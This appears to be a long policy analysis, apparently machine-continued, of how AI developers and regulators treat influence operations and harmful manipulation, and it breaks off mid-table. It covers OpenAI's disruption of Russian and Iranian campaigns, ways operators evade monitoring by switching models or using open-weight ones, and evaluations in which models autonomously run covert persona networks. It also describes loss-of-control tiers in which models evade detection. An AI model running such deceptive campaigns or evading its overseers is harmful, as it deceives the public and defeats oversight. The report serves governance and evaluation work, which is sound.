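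The action that reached furthest was an email to schools. The operators reported that in May 2026 they had posed as the education authority for Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian independence movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place at a school, and that after a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

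OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the highest rating it has given, because a politician had responded in public. The school event and the politician's response are on the public record, but the main evidence that the operators' email caused the event is their own report. OpenAI warned that the operators had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

The Iranian operation used AI for more of its writing. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, draft pitches to editors from seven invented journalists, and produce batches of comments in English and Persian. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. Another, the UK-based Middle East Monitor, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists,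 according to NBC News reporting that NPR cites. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments, which drew few views or replies, Category 2. It thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but could not identify the firm.

OpenAI's investigators choose not to publish all their detection methods, but both groups left the kinds of traces that Nimmo had described in June. They wrote prompts mainly in Russian or Persian, hid their location with VPNs, and gave ChatGPT material for internal reports on their own covert work. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who studies online influence operations, told NPR that the Russians had tried to use AI as a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught". He thought the Iranians had gained more from AI, because the model gave them language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

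OpenAI concluded that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". In both, people chose the targets and invented the false fronts, while a model helped with particular tasks. A pre-release test of autonomy would therefore have had little bearing on either case. A test of persuasiveness would also have missed the Peruvian hoax, because the schools responded to a forged sender rather than a well-argued message.

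The Social Research Center is easy to confuse with the International Burke Institute, another fake institute that OpenAI had exposed six weeks earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published on 3 September, is about the Burke Institute, which claimed to be an Israeli expert community and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work.

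The Council's article states that the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute, but OpenAI described a narrower use. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), it found that the operators had used ChatGPT to write promotional posts and replies and to design logos for Telegram channels, and that its models had not generated the website's articles. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category 3. Meta then used information from OpenAI to remove related activity from Facebook and Instagram. The institute's website was still online and publishing in early September.

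### How the two routes differ

A tracked category and a usage policy lead OpenAI to act at different moments and on different evidence.

| | Tracked category in the Preparedness Framework | Usage policies and investigations |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI acts | Before release, and during development if a model reaches Critical | Once people are using the model |
| What triggers action | Evidence that a model has reached a capability threshold | Evidence that particular users are breaking the rules |
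| Who must be told | The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership; OpenAI also undertakes to publish its findings with each frontier model | Nobody outside the company, under the usage policies; OpenAI chooses what to share with platforms, authorities and the public |
| Whether a failure can stop a launch | Yes, a model at High cannot be released without sufficient safeguards | Not by any stated rule; the usual penalty is a ban |

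OpenAI says in its usage policies that it reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but it makes no similar promise for influence operations. In October it did inform the relevant authorities about both cases, but it did not name the outlets that had published the Iranian articles. Journalists identified some of them. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article and used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that AI companies should make such reporting routine, as social media companies have done over the past decade.

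An influence operation could still affect a launch indirectly. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI said that the teams that monitor usage pass what they learn to the teams that make models safer, and that a committee of its board can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. The committee could presumably do so if investigators found that a new model was running whole campaigns. But OpenAI has not said what finding would require a delay, so the decision would be at the committee's discretion.

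### OpenAI's case for monitoring

OpenAI thinks monitoring works better against influence operations than testing models beforehand, and its investigators have given some good reasons for this view. A covert operation is harmful largely because of who is posting and what they are hiding, and neither is a property of the model. Reach also depends heavily on the account. Nimmo described a Russian operator who asked ChatGPT for a handful of tweets about Ukraine, six of which his team found on X within about half a day. The most viewed tweet had 155,000 views and came from an account with 800,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 800 followers.

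Nobody could have predicted that difference by testing the model's writing. Monitoring also shows investigators which tactics operators choose. OpenAI compared the 30 covert influence operations it had exposed by October 2026 and found that those placing material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. This would have been hard to learn in a laboratory.

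The argument is weaker against a test of autonomy. Testers don't need to know a future user's intentions to test whether an agent can open accounts, keep hundreds of identities consistent and replace the ones it loses. They could run this test before release, much as OpenAI tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack without help. In cybersecurity, OpenAI uses both testing and monitoring.

OpenAI can also report only the operations its monitoring detects, a view Nimmo called "our little slice of the AI world". The 30 exposed operations are therefore a poor guide to how many exist, or to how automated the undetected ones are.

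### What a ban cannot do

Some operators return after OpenAI exposes them. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called "Stop News" in October 2024. A year later, in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), it reported banning more accounts that were trying to produce material for the same campaign, now aimed at Africa and the United Kingdom. The activity looked like the work of a marketing company. A firm that sells influence has a commercial reason to return, and opening new accounts costs little.

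The operators of "Stop News" also used other companies' AI tools to make videos, which they posted on YouTube. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reported that it was increasingly finding people who used several models. An operator might use ChatGPT to write the prompt for a video and another company's model to generate it. Each developer sees only part of such an operation, and that part can look innocent. If one developer closes the accounts, the operator can move the work to another. DiResta reports that propagandists already use other developers' models. Besides the Iranians who planned campaigns with Anthropic's Claude, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used it to mass-produce articles.

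OpenAI also cannot withdraw what it has already supplied. The Iranian articles had been appearing for more than a year when it published its findings, and posts by one invented journalist were still on the community pages of the American site Daily Kos afterwards. Code is a more serious problem for anyone worried about autonomy, because software that works will keep working after a ban. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese operators who asked ChatGPT for software to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms.

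An operator can also stop using monitored services and run an open-weight model on their own computers. They can then write prompts in Russian, keep Moscow office hours and draft reports to their superiors without any developer's investigators seeing the traffic. Social media companies can still detect the fake accounts, but they lose the operators' own descriptions of what they were doing, which made the October cases unusually clear.

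## What do the law and other developers' frameworks require on manipulation?

European law now requires developers of the most advanced AI models to address harmful manipulation. The code of practice that OpenAI signed requires risk tiers for it, but OpenAI has published none. Developers that do set a manipulation threshold have based it on how strongly a model influences people, not on how much of a campaign it can run on its own. Meta comes closest to an autonomy-based threshold, but it applies the idea to scams.

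### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and published the final version on 10 July 2025, less than three months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. The third draft, published about a month before that removal, already covered harmful manipulation.

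Future of Life Institute's online *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the part of the Code on systemic risk. Appendix 1.4 names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the target is a large population or a few people who make high-stakes decisions. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised messages. The appendix highlights long exchanges with a model, and influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. It lists damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights as a possible result.

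The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. Under the Code, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Speed and irreversibility can strengthen the case, but neither is required. A slow harm that a society could eventually repair would fail OpenAI's last criterion for a tracked category, but it could still be a systemic risk under the Code.

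Most of the definition concerns persuasion, but it also includes deception, which makes it broader. The Code's glossary describes deception as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. The agent in the harbour-fee example fits that description because its 400 invented residents would give the council a false belief about local opinion, even if they never changed any resident's mind. A city council is probably too small a target for this to be a systemic risk, but a national parliament would be large enough.

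Autonomy appears in a different appendix, among the possible sources of systemic risk. The drafters listed the ability to operate autonomously, plan over long periods and use tools, including a computer. They also listed weak human oversight and how easily a model can be run at scale. Under the Code, a signatory could define its manipulation tiers by autonomy.

Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to define measurable tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do. The signatory can add other criteria, such as the model's tendency to behave in a certain way. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, presumably so that the company decides in advance what it will do about a more capable model.

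The Code lets a company use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, but not for the four risks in Appendix 1.4, which include manipulation. The company must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until it has reduced the risk.

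The drafters left the content of the tiers to each company, but were more specific about testing. Evaluators must be at least as good at getting results out of a model as the people likely to misuse it, and must give the model tools like those it would have in real use. For an influence operation, that would presumably mean a browser and software for managing accounts, so a test in which the model only writes an essay would not be enough. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

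### What European regulators can enforce

The EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) says the start of enforcement makes Brussels the world's top AI regulator. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

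The powers belong to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to correct a problem or take a model off the market, and impose fines. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

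Companies that did not sign the Code still have to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on manipulation. Meta refused to sign, so it must show that it meets its legal duties in some other way, but it has not promised to write tiers for manipulation. The 180 or more organisations that Xinhua mentions signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

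Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, within weeks of gaining the power to do so. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act, which requires them to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

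The AI Office may not have enough people to test many models itself. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The AI Office also depends on companies to report incidents. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

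Other parts of the Act apply to influence operations more directly. Since August 2026, chatbot providers have had to ensure that people are informed they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest has generally had to disclose that AI generated it. The AI Office and national authorities can also act against prohibited systems, including some that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. A persona network would break the disclosure rules almost by definition. But unlike the model developers with duties under the Act, which regulators can find, its operators already hide their identity and often work from another country. The disclosure rules are therefore more likely to affect a marketing firm in Europe than a foreign intelligence service.

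### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

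The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- it evades the control of its developer or user

Manipulation is not on the list. An influence operation also does not fit easily into a "single incident", because it may consist of thousands of posts over many months. If people died in a riot after such a campaign, a prosecutor would have to trace the deaths to the model and then show that the model had done one of the three listed things.

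California lawmakers did treat autonomy as important, since the second item applies only when a model acts without meaningful oversight. Theft in this law includes obtaining money by deception, so the law could cover an agent that ran hundreds of fake identities to defraud pensioners if the losses were large enough. It would not cover an agent that used the same identities to influence an election, unless the agent also committed one of the listed crimes or escaped control.

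### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of 28 May 2026 is its official framework under California's law and the public summary of a fuller framework under the EU's Code. OpenAI took its examples of severe harm from California's figures and its list of risks from the EU's Code, so harmful manipulation appears beside a measure of harm that hardly suits it. There is no outright contradiction, because OpenAI wrote that severe harm "includes" losses on that scale, which leaves room for other kinds of harm.

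OpenAI also changed the EU's definition of harmful manipulation in Appendix 1.4. Its version adds influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, and omits persuasion, personalised targeting and high-stakes decision-makers. The EU's definition mostly describes ways of influencing a person, while OpenAI's describes organised campaigns. A threshold based on autonomy would fit OpenAI's definition better than the EU's, because it would measure how much of the organising a model can do.

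The same document's cybersecurity tiers contain suitable language for such a threshold. A model reaches Tier 2 if it removes a bottleneck for small organisations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's examples for Tier 3 include "self-directed campaign orchestration", adaptation to defences and long operations without human intervention, and this wording would need little change to describe a persona network that runs itself.

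The tiers for loss of control also come close to covering influence operations. At Tier 3, a model can work alone for long periods, avoid detection while it carries out detailed plans, and gain resources despite active countermeasures. An agent that maintains hundreds of fake accounts on a platform that is trying to remove them would need some of these abilities. But OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model. A propaganda agent that does what its operator wants is under control, so this category does not cover the harm it does.

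OpenAI printed only a short paragraph on its "exploratory" approach to manipulation. It wrote that "this risk tier is subject to further research", although no tier appears before that phrase. The phrase could be left over from a template or refer to a tier in the unpublished version.

### Does the framework satisfy the Code?

The table compares the Code's main requirements for each of the four specified risks with what OpenAI has published on manipulation.

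| What a signatory must do | What OpenAI's public framework contains |
|---|---|
| Define measurable tiers based on capability, with at least one not yet reached | No tiers |
| Describe the safeguards needed at each tier | Monitoring and other system-level measures, not linked to any tier |
| Estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | No estimate, for this or any other risk |
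| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods | A stated preference for monitoring over tests before release |
| Estimate the probability and severity of harm | A statement that the approach is at an early stage |
| Monitor the model after release | A commitment to monitor, which OpenAI considers the best measure for many of these risks |

The published text does not meet the requirement for tiers, but OpenAI may still be complying with the Code, because the full version could contain tiers for manipulation. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework but need to publish only a summary, which may leave out material whose release would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

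In May 2026, OpenAI seems more likely to have had no settled tiers for manipulation than to have kept them secret. It published its tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where details would seem more useful to an attacker. In a passage about its actual practice, it also said that it currently estimates severity and probability for the other three risks.

OpenAI's explanation is that the area is new. The Code makes some allowance for this, since a risk estimate can be as simple as a rating of "moderate", and the drafters expected methods to improve. But they also invoked the precautionary principle for risks that lack scientific data, and they exempted none of the four specified risks from tiers.

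OpenAI has better grounds for preferring monitoring, because its investigators learn a lot from watching real operators. But under the Code, monitoring supplements testing before release and cannot replace it. A company that thinks this requirement is misguided can argue for changing the Code, or try to show the AI Office that it complies with the Act by other means.

OpenAI commits to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. For manipulation, however, its public document gives reviewers nothing to compare a model with. They could still delay a release, but the document states no finding that would require them to.

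OpenAI has committed to assessing its framework at least once a year and, if it finds that it is not following the Code, writing a plan to fix that. It has also committed to publishing an explanation of any material change within 30 days. The AI Office can already ask OpenAI how it evaluates manipulation, without waiting for that assessment.

### Thresholds at other developers

Google DeepMind did nearly the opposite of OpenAI. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", its term for a capability threshold. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour as they interact with it in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind tests for this by running experiments that measure whether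 the model changes what human participants believe or do.

The threshold depends on persuasive effect and the scale of the harm, so it would probably miss an agent that runs 400 unconvincing personas. It does show that a large developer considers manipulation measurable enough to include in a safety framework, which weakens the argument that the field is too young for any tier.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, also included persuasion and manipulation in the framework it published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for a risk it considers intolerable. In tests from the same month, the laboratory placed most of the models it examined between the two lines for persuasion and manipulation, and none crossed a red line. Here too, the trigger was how effectively the models influenced the people they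 talked to.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but left persuasion out of its commitments because, it said, the capability was not yet well enough understood. xAI's August 2025 framework concentrated on biological, chemical and cyber misuse and on loss of control. Both companies signed the Code's safety chapter, so they must give the AI Office risk tiers for manipulation whatever their own policies contain.

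Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, but not manipulation. Manipulation is also missing from Meta's list of emerging risks to study before setting thresholds, which includes risks such as AI that controls swarms of drones. Meta uses nearly the same criteria as OpenAI for including a risk, and leaves catastrophic harms that unfold gradually to its other safety processes. It has more of those processes than most AI developers because it owns Facebook and Instagram and can remove fake accounts itself.

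Yet in the cybersecurity section of its framework, Meta describes something very close to an autonomous persona network. Meta wants to prevent, among other outcomes, mass casualties or heavy financial losses from large-scale scams. It lists the tasks that AI might automate: choosing victims, inventing personas, gaining people's trust over time, avoiding detection, coordinating across platforms and moving the money. An influence operation involves much the same work, except for moving the money.

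Meta lists "automated account management" among the abilities it associates with this scenario. An AI with that ability could create and run tens of thousands of realistic accounts across several platforms and get past their verification systems, with minimal human intervention. This trigger combines scale with autonomy. The persuasiveness of any single message matters much less, because a scammer with so many accounts can still succeed if most people don't fall for the scam.

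Meta rates a model High if releasing it could contribute substantially to such a scenario, and it can't release a High model until safeguards bring the risk back down. Meta asks experts which parts of a scam currently hold criminals back, then tests whether the model can do those parts. It gives no threshold score for scams, but for hacking, a model that solves fewer than 75% of simple challenges in every category, given ten attempts at each, needs no further testing.

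A test of account management built for scams would also reveal much of what a propagandist could do with the same model. The safeguards might help less against propaganda, because Meta would have reason to block requests that resemble fraud, while an operator who wanted 10,000 invented voters would ask for something different. The framework still answers one objection to an autonomy-based threshold, that the ability to run fake accounts is too vague to describe, because Meta has described it and committed to testing for it where the result would be financial ruin.

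### METR's unfinished tier

METR, an evaluation group that compares safety frameworks, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a model that companies could adapt to comply with the Code. For cyber offence, METR suggested a tier based on how long the model's tasks would take a human expert. For harmful manipulation, it copied the definition from Appendix 1.4, noted that developers should define a measurable tier, and wrote "Risk tier: …".

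An earlier METR draft, based on the third draft of the Code, did define this tier. A model would reach it if it could manipulate people at scale into harmful actions they would not otherwise take, by exploiting cognitive weaknesses, creating highly persuasive false beliefs or generating deeply personalised campaigns. In a note, METR called this definition vague and suggested that developers make it more specific. By August 2025, METR had removed the definition without replacing it.

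METR also left other parts of the subject open. It wrote example scenarios for cyberattacks, weapons and several forms of loss of control, but none for manipulation. Both studies it suggested as evaluations measure how persuasive a model's writing is. Its suggested safeguards were more complete and included usage policies, conversation monitoring, and cooperation with social media platforms that use the model.

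The blank is weak evidence that nobody could write a good tier, because METR offered the document as a template and left other gaps for companies to fill. In a November 2025 revision, METR added that it did not consider the example state of the art. Still, the definition METR abandoned and both tests it suggested depended on how strongly a model could influence people. For cyber offence, METR had asked how much skilled work a model could do by itself, but it did not ask this about influence operations.

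## What would a threshold based on autonomy say?

Anthropic has published a threshold for influence operations that depends largely on autonomy, which makes it an exception among developers that set thresholds for manipulation. Nobody appears to have drafted one for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Such a threshold could require that an AI system run an operation fully autonomously from a stated goal, remove the labour bottleneck, or match the cost of a human team. These three candidates are reconstructions that combine parts of Anthropic's tiers, an academic definition of AI swarms, and the wording that OpenAI and METR use for cyberattacks. No organisation has proposed them in this form.

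### Anthropic's two tiers

According to Anthropic's overview of its voluntary commitments, the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Its tiers for manipulation are in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law. When Anthropic announced that framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. It added manipulation later, presumably because the EU's Code requires tiers for it.

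In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on how the model performed in safety tests, Anthropic summarises the two tiers:

- Tier 1: the model can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that normally takes several sophisticated actors.
- Tier 2: the model can run deceptive influence operations end-to-end, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships and exploit trust by itself, and to manipulate people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

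Tier 1 measures how much work the model takes over. Tier 2 requires both autonomy and persuasive skill, so a model that ran a thousand dull accounts for a year without help would not reach it unless it could also win people's trust. The agent in the harbour-fee example would probably reach Tier 1 but not Tier 2.

Anthropic's summary does not explain how to divide a campaign into steps, or what the 10% is a share of. It could be working hours, decisions or actions, and these shares can differ enormously. The card also gives no reason for choosing 50% and 10%.

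Anthropic tests for these abilities by telling a model to run a campaign lasting several weeks in a simulation of several social media platforms. It introduced the test in spring 2026, when it first checked whether its models could plan and run a campaign "end-to-end without human prompting". The original version counted how many of 70 success criteria a model met, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a third-party summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also lists manipulation among the risks that external testers, including government organisations, examined.

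In July 2026 Anthropic made the simulation more demanding. The model now has to find phone numbers and email addresses before it can open accounts, and it has to cope with bans and limits on how often it can post. The three levels of difficulty differ in the number of personas, the set of platforms and the length of the campaign. In some runs the operator orders a change in the campaign's aim halfway through, so even this test of autonomy allows some human direction. The model attempts each of two scenarios eight times at each level, and Anthropic reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level. Anthropic tests a version of the model with less training to refuse harmful requests, because the released version refuses the task.

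A threshold also needs a rule that connects scores to tiers. Anthropic links a range of scores to Tier 2, but the card does not give the range. Mythos 5.1 scored within that range, but Anthropic still called Tier 2 "inconclusive", partly because the simulation cannot show how real people would respond.

### Five properties of an AI swarm

Anthropic's tiers give proportions but describe the operation itself only briefly. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in January 2026, describes it more fully. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties, listed on the left of the table. The checks on the right are reconstructions of how a developer might test for each property.

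| Property | What a tester could check |
|---|---|
| Persistent identities and memory | Whether each persona's life story, opinions and past conversations stay consistent for weeks |
| Coordination towards shared aims, with varied tone and content | Whether the accounts support the same aim without posting near-identical text or posting in step |
| Real-time adaptation to engagement, platform signals and human responses | Whether the model changes its approach after a ban, a hostile reply or a fall in interest |
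| Minimal human oversight | How many decisions people make during the run, and how much time they spend on them |
| Ability to operate across platforms | Whether the model can keep its personas going on several platforms with different rules |

Of the five properties, only minimal oversight concerns autonomy in the strict sense. A simple spam bot can run for months without supervision, but it repeats the same message on a fixed schedule, and platforms have long known how to find such bots. A threshold based only on whether a model can operate without human direction would therefore include programs that nobody worries about. The other four properties specify what the model must be able to do alone.

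The definition contains no numbers. Schroeder and colleagues imagine a single adversary running thousands of personas, but they set no minimum number of agents, minimum duration or limit on human involvement. They were describing a threat, so they didn't need to. The defence they put first is for platforms to continuously scan live traffic for unlikely patterns of coordination and submit to public audits. A developer that wanted to use the definition as a threshold would have to add the numbers itself.

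A threshold based on autonomy would also have to leave out the word "malicious", because the skills that sustain a covert network would also serve a company that runs many openly labelled customer-service agents. Schroeder and colleagues accept that personal AI tools could broaden civic life, for instance by helping people who lack time or do not speak the language well, if the tools disclosed what they were and impersonated nobody.

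### Wording from the cyberattack thresholds

OpenAI has already written part of an autonomy-based threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations". OpenAI explains that automation could increase the volume of existing attacks enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The Critical threshold includes novel attacks on hardened targets by a model "given only a high level desired goal".

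Much of this applies to influence operations. "End-to-end" would mean every stage from planning and account creation to adjustment, and a hardened target would be a platform that actively removes fake accounts. Novelty is a less useful criterion. OpenAI treats novel cyberattacks as the most serious because defenders cannot predict them, but a persona network can be effective using methods that investigators have known for years, as long as they do not find the network.

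OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy would need little change. It excludes influence operations only because they have no High threshold, so adding one would automatically make the definition cover a model that could run a persona network alone.

OpenAI's framework also uses an amount of human work to define a dangerous capability. A model reaches High for AI self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

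METR describes two example tiers for cyber offence and gives a numerical threshold for each. In the lower tier, a model can carry out damaging attacks autonomously at a cost "comparable to or less than" that of hiring human experts. METR would place a model in this tier if it could solve, with 50% reliability, problems that take a median expert eight hours. The higher tier covers sophisticated campaigns lasting several days, and its test problems would take an expert 40 hours. The hours measure how hard a task is for a person, and the model may need far less time.

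Measuring tasks by the hours they take people is harder for influence operations than for hacking. A six-week campaign has no clear point at which it has succeeded, as a hacking problem does when it is solved. Twenty people working on such a campaign would put in several thousand hours, but most of that time would go into replies that take a few minutes each. A model might write each reply well and still lose track of the campaign. A better measure would be how long the model can keep the whole network of accounts running and consistent without help.

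The 50% figure also means something different when an operation has many stages. Suppose a campaign has six stages, the model succeeds at each half the time, and one failure ends the campaign. The model would complete one campaign in 64, or about 1.6%. If it can notice a failure and try each stage up to three times, its chance of success rises to 87.5% at each stage and about 45% for the whole campaign. This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, which real ones rarely are, but it suggests that a test should let the model recover from failures, as Anthropic's simulation does, because an operator can usually replace a lost account.

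### Full autonomy from a stated goal

A full-autonomy threshold could read: "Given only a high-level goal, the model can plan and run, without human direction, a covert persona network for 30 days across several platforms that are trying to remove it." This combines OpenAI's wording for Critical cyberattacks with the swarm definition.

A tester would give the model one instruction and a realistic set of tools, then leave it alone for 30 days. The tester would record how many personas were still active at the end, whether they had contradicted themselves, and whether the model had responded to bans and changes in interest. The model might cross the threshold if, in at least half of its runs, it kept 80% of the planned personas active and consistent for all 30 days. These figures are placeholders, and a developer would have to justify its own.

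The test is fairly easy to understand, and developers can automate it. TechLetters' *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation* describes a simulated operation of this kind, run mainly with an open-weight model. But the test's result depends heavily on the simulated platform. If its defences are weaker than a real platform's, the model will seem more capable than it is. If they are stricter, or the tester gives the model poor tools, a dangerous model may seem harmless.

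The threshold is also likely to trigger late. Operators gain most of the benefit of automation while a few people are still involved, so cheap, large campaigns could become common before any model met the definition. If the threshold requires full autonomy, an operator can also avoid it by keeping one person involved.

### Removing the labour bottleneck

A labour threshold would instead measure how many people an operation still needs. It could read: "Compared with the tools available in 2021, the model reduces the human work needed to run a persona network by at least 90%." The 2021 baseline comes from OpenAI's rule that a tracked risk must be net new. The idea resembles OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic's Tier 1.

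*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what such a test should establish. Evaluators should identify the harm, the actor, the tools the actor already has, and the bottleneck the model removes or weakens. They should then measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, and record the human interventions and physical constraints that remain. For example, an influence campaign might still need people to approve its themes or a supply of phone numbers.

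The most direct test would have two teams run the same simulated campaign, one with the model and one with older tools, and compare the staff hours each needed to maintain the same number of consistent personas. This would take weeks, and developers that release models every few months may not want to wait. A faster method would be to estimate how long people spend on each stage of a campaign and test which stages the model can take over, though the estimates would be rough.

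The percentage determines which stages of a campaign a model must take on to cross the threshold. Suppose that writing and replying take up 80% of the hours in a campaign. A model that did all of this work but nothing else would cut the human hours by 80%, so a team one-fifth of the original size could run the campaign. That would cross a 50% threshold but not a 90% one, which would also require the model to do half of the remaining planning and coordination. A developer that set the figure too low would therefore be measuring whether the model writes well, which language models have done for years.

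False alarms are a serious problem because public relations firms and political campaigns also employ people to write, schedule and reply, and a model that saves them time will usually save a propagandist time too. The tester could reduce this overlap by counting only work specific to covert operations, such as keeping false identities consistent or replacing banned accounts.

The threshold could also miss a dangerous model, or trigger on a harmless one, if labour is no longer what limits campaigns. In Nimmo's example of Russian tweets about Ukraine, the audience depended largely on how many followers the account already had. A model that does nearly all of the writing but cannot obtain an audience leaves the main constraint in place. A single percentage would hide this, but recording the remaining constraints, as CSIS advises, would help to reveal it.

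### Cost parity with a human team

A threshold based on cost parity would compare money instead of hours. It could read: "The model can run a persona network at a total cost no higher than that of a human team producing the same activity." This comparison comes from METR's example tier for cyberattacks.

To apply the threshold, a tester would add up the cost of running the model, the wages of anyone still involved, and the cost of accounts and other supplies, including what was spent on failed attempts. The model would cross the threshold if this total were equal to or lower than the cost of a human team doing the same work to the same standard. If attempts are independent and a failure costs as much as a success, the average cost of a completed task is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. For example, a task that costs $4 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs an average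 of $8 to complete.

METR states its tier in terms of cost but measures it by the length of the tasks a model can solve. A model could solve the eight-hour problems and still cost more than the expert, or cost very little and solve only shorter ones. An influence threshold based on cost parity would therefore need an actual budget.

Even a careful budget would go out of date quickly. A model could cross the threshold months after its release because its developer cut the price, even if its capabilities hadn't changed. Wages also differ between countries, so the same model could be more expensive than paid posters in one place and much cheaper in another. And a government may pay more for automation so that fewer people know about an important campaign, in which case a model would be useful to it before reaching cost parity.

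### One invented operation under all three

An example with invented figures shows how much the three thresholds can differ. Suppose a national government secretly wants an unpopular fuel tax to look popular. It plans to run 600 personas for 60 days, each posting or replying five times a day, for a total of 180,000 posts and replies.

Without a capable model, the government would employ 20 people for eight hours a day over 60 days. At $6 an hour, their 9,600 hours of work would cost $57,600. With an agent, it would need one operator, who would make 12 decisions a day about themes and audiences and spend five minutes on each. The operator would work 60 hours in total and cost $360. The agent would cost 35 cents per post or reply, including failed attempts, or $63,000 overall. Accounts and other supplies would cost the same in both cases.

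| Threshold | Deciding figure | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
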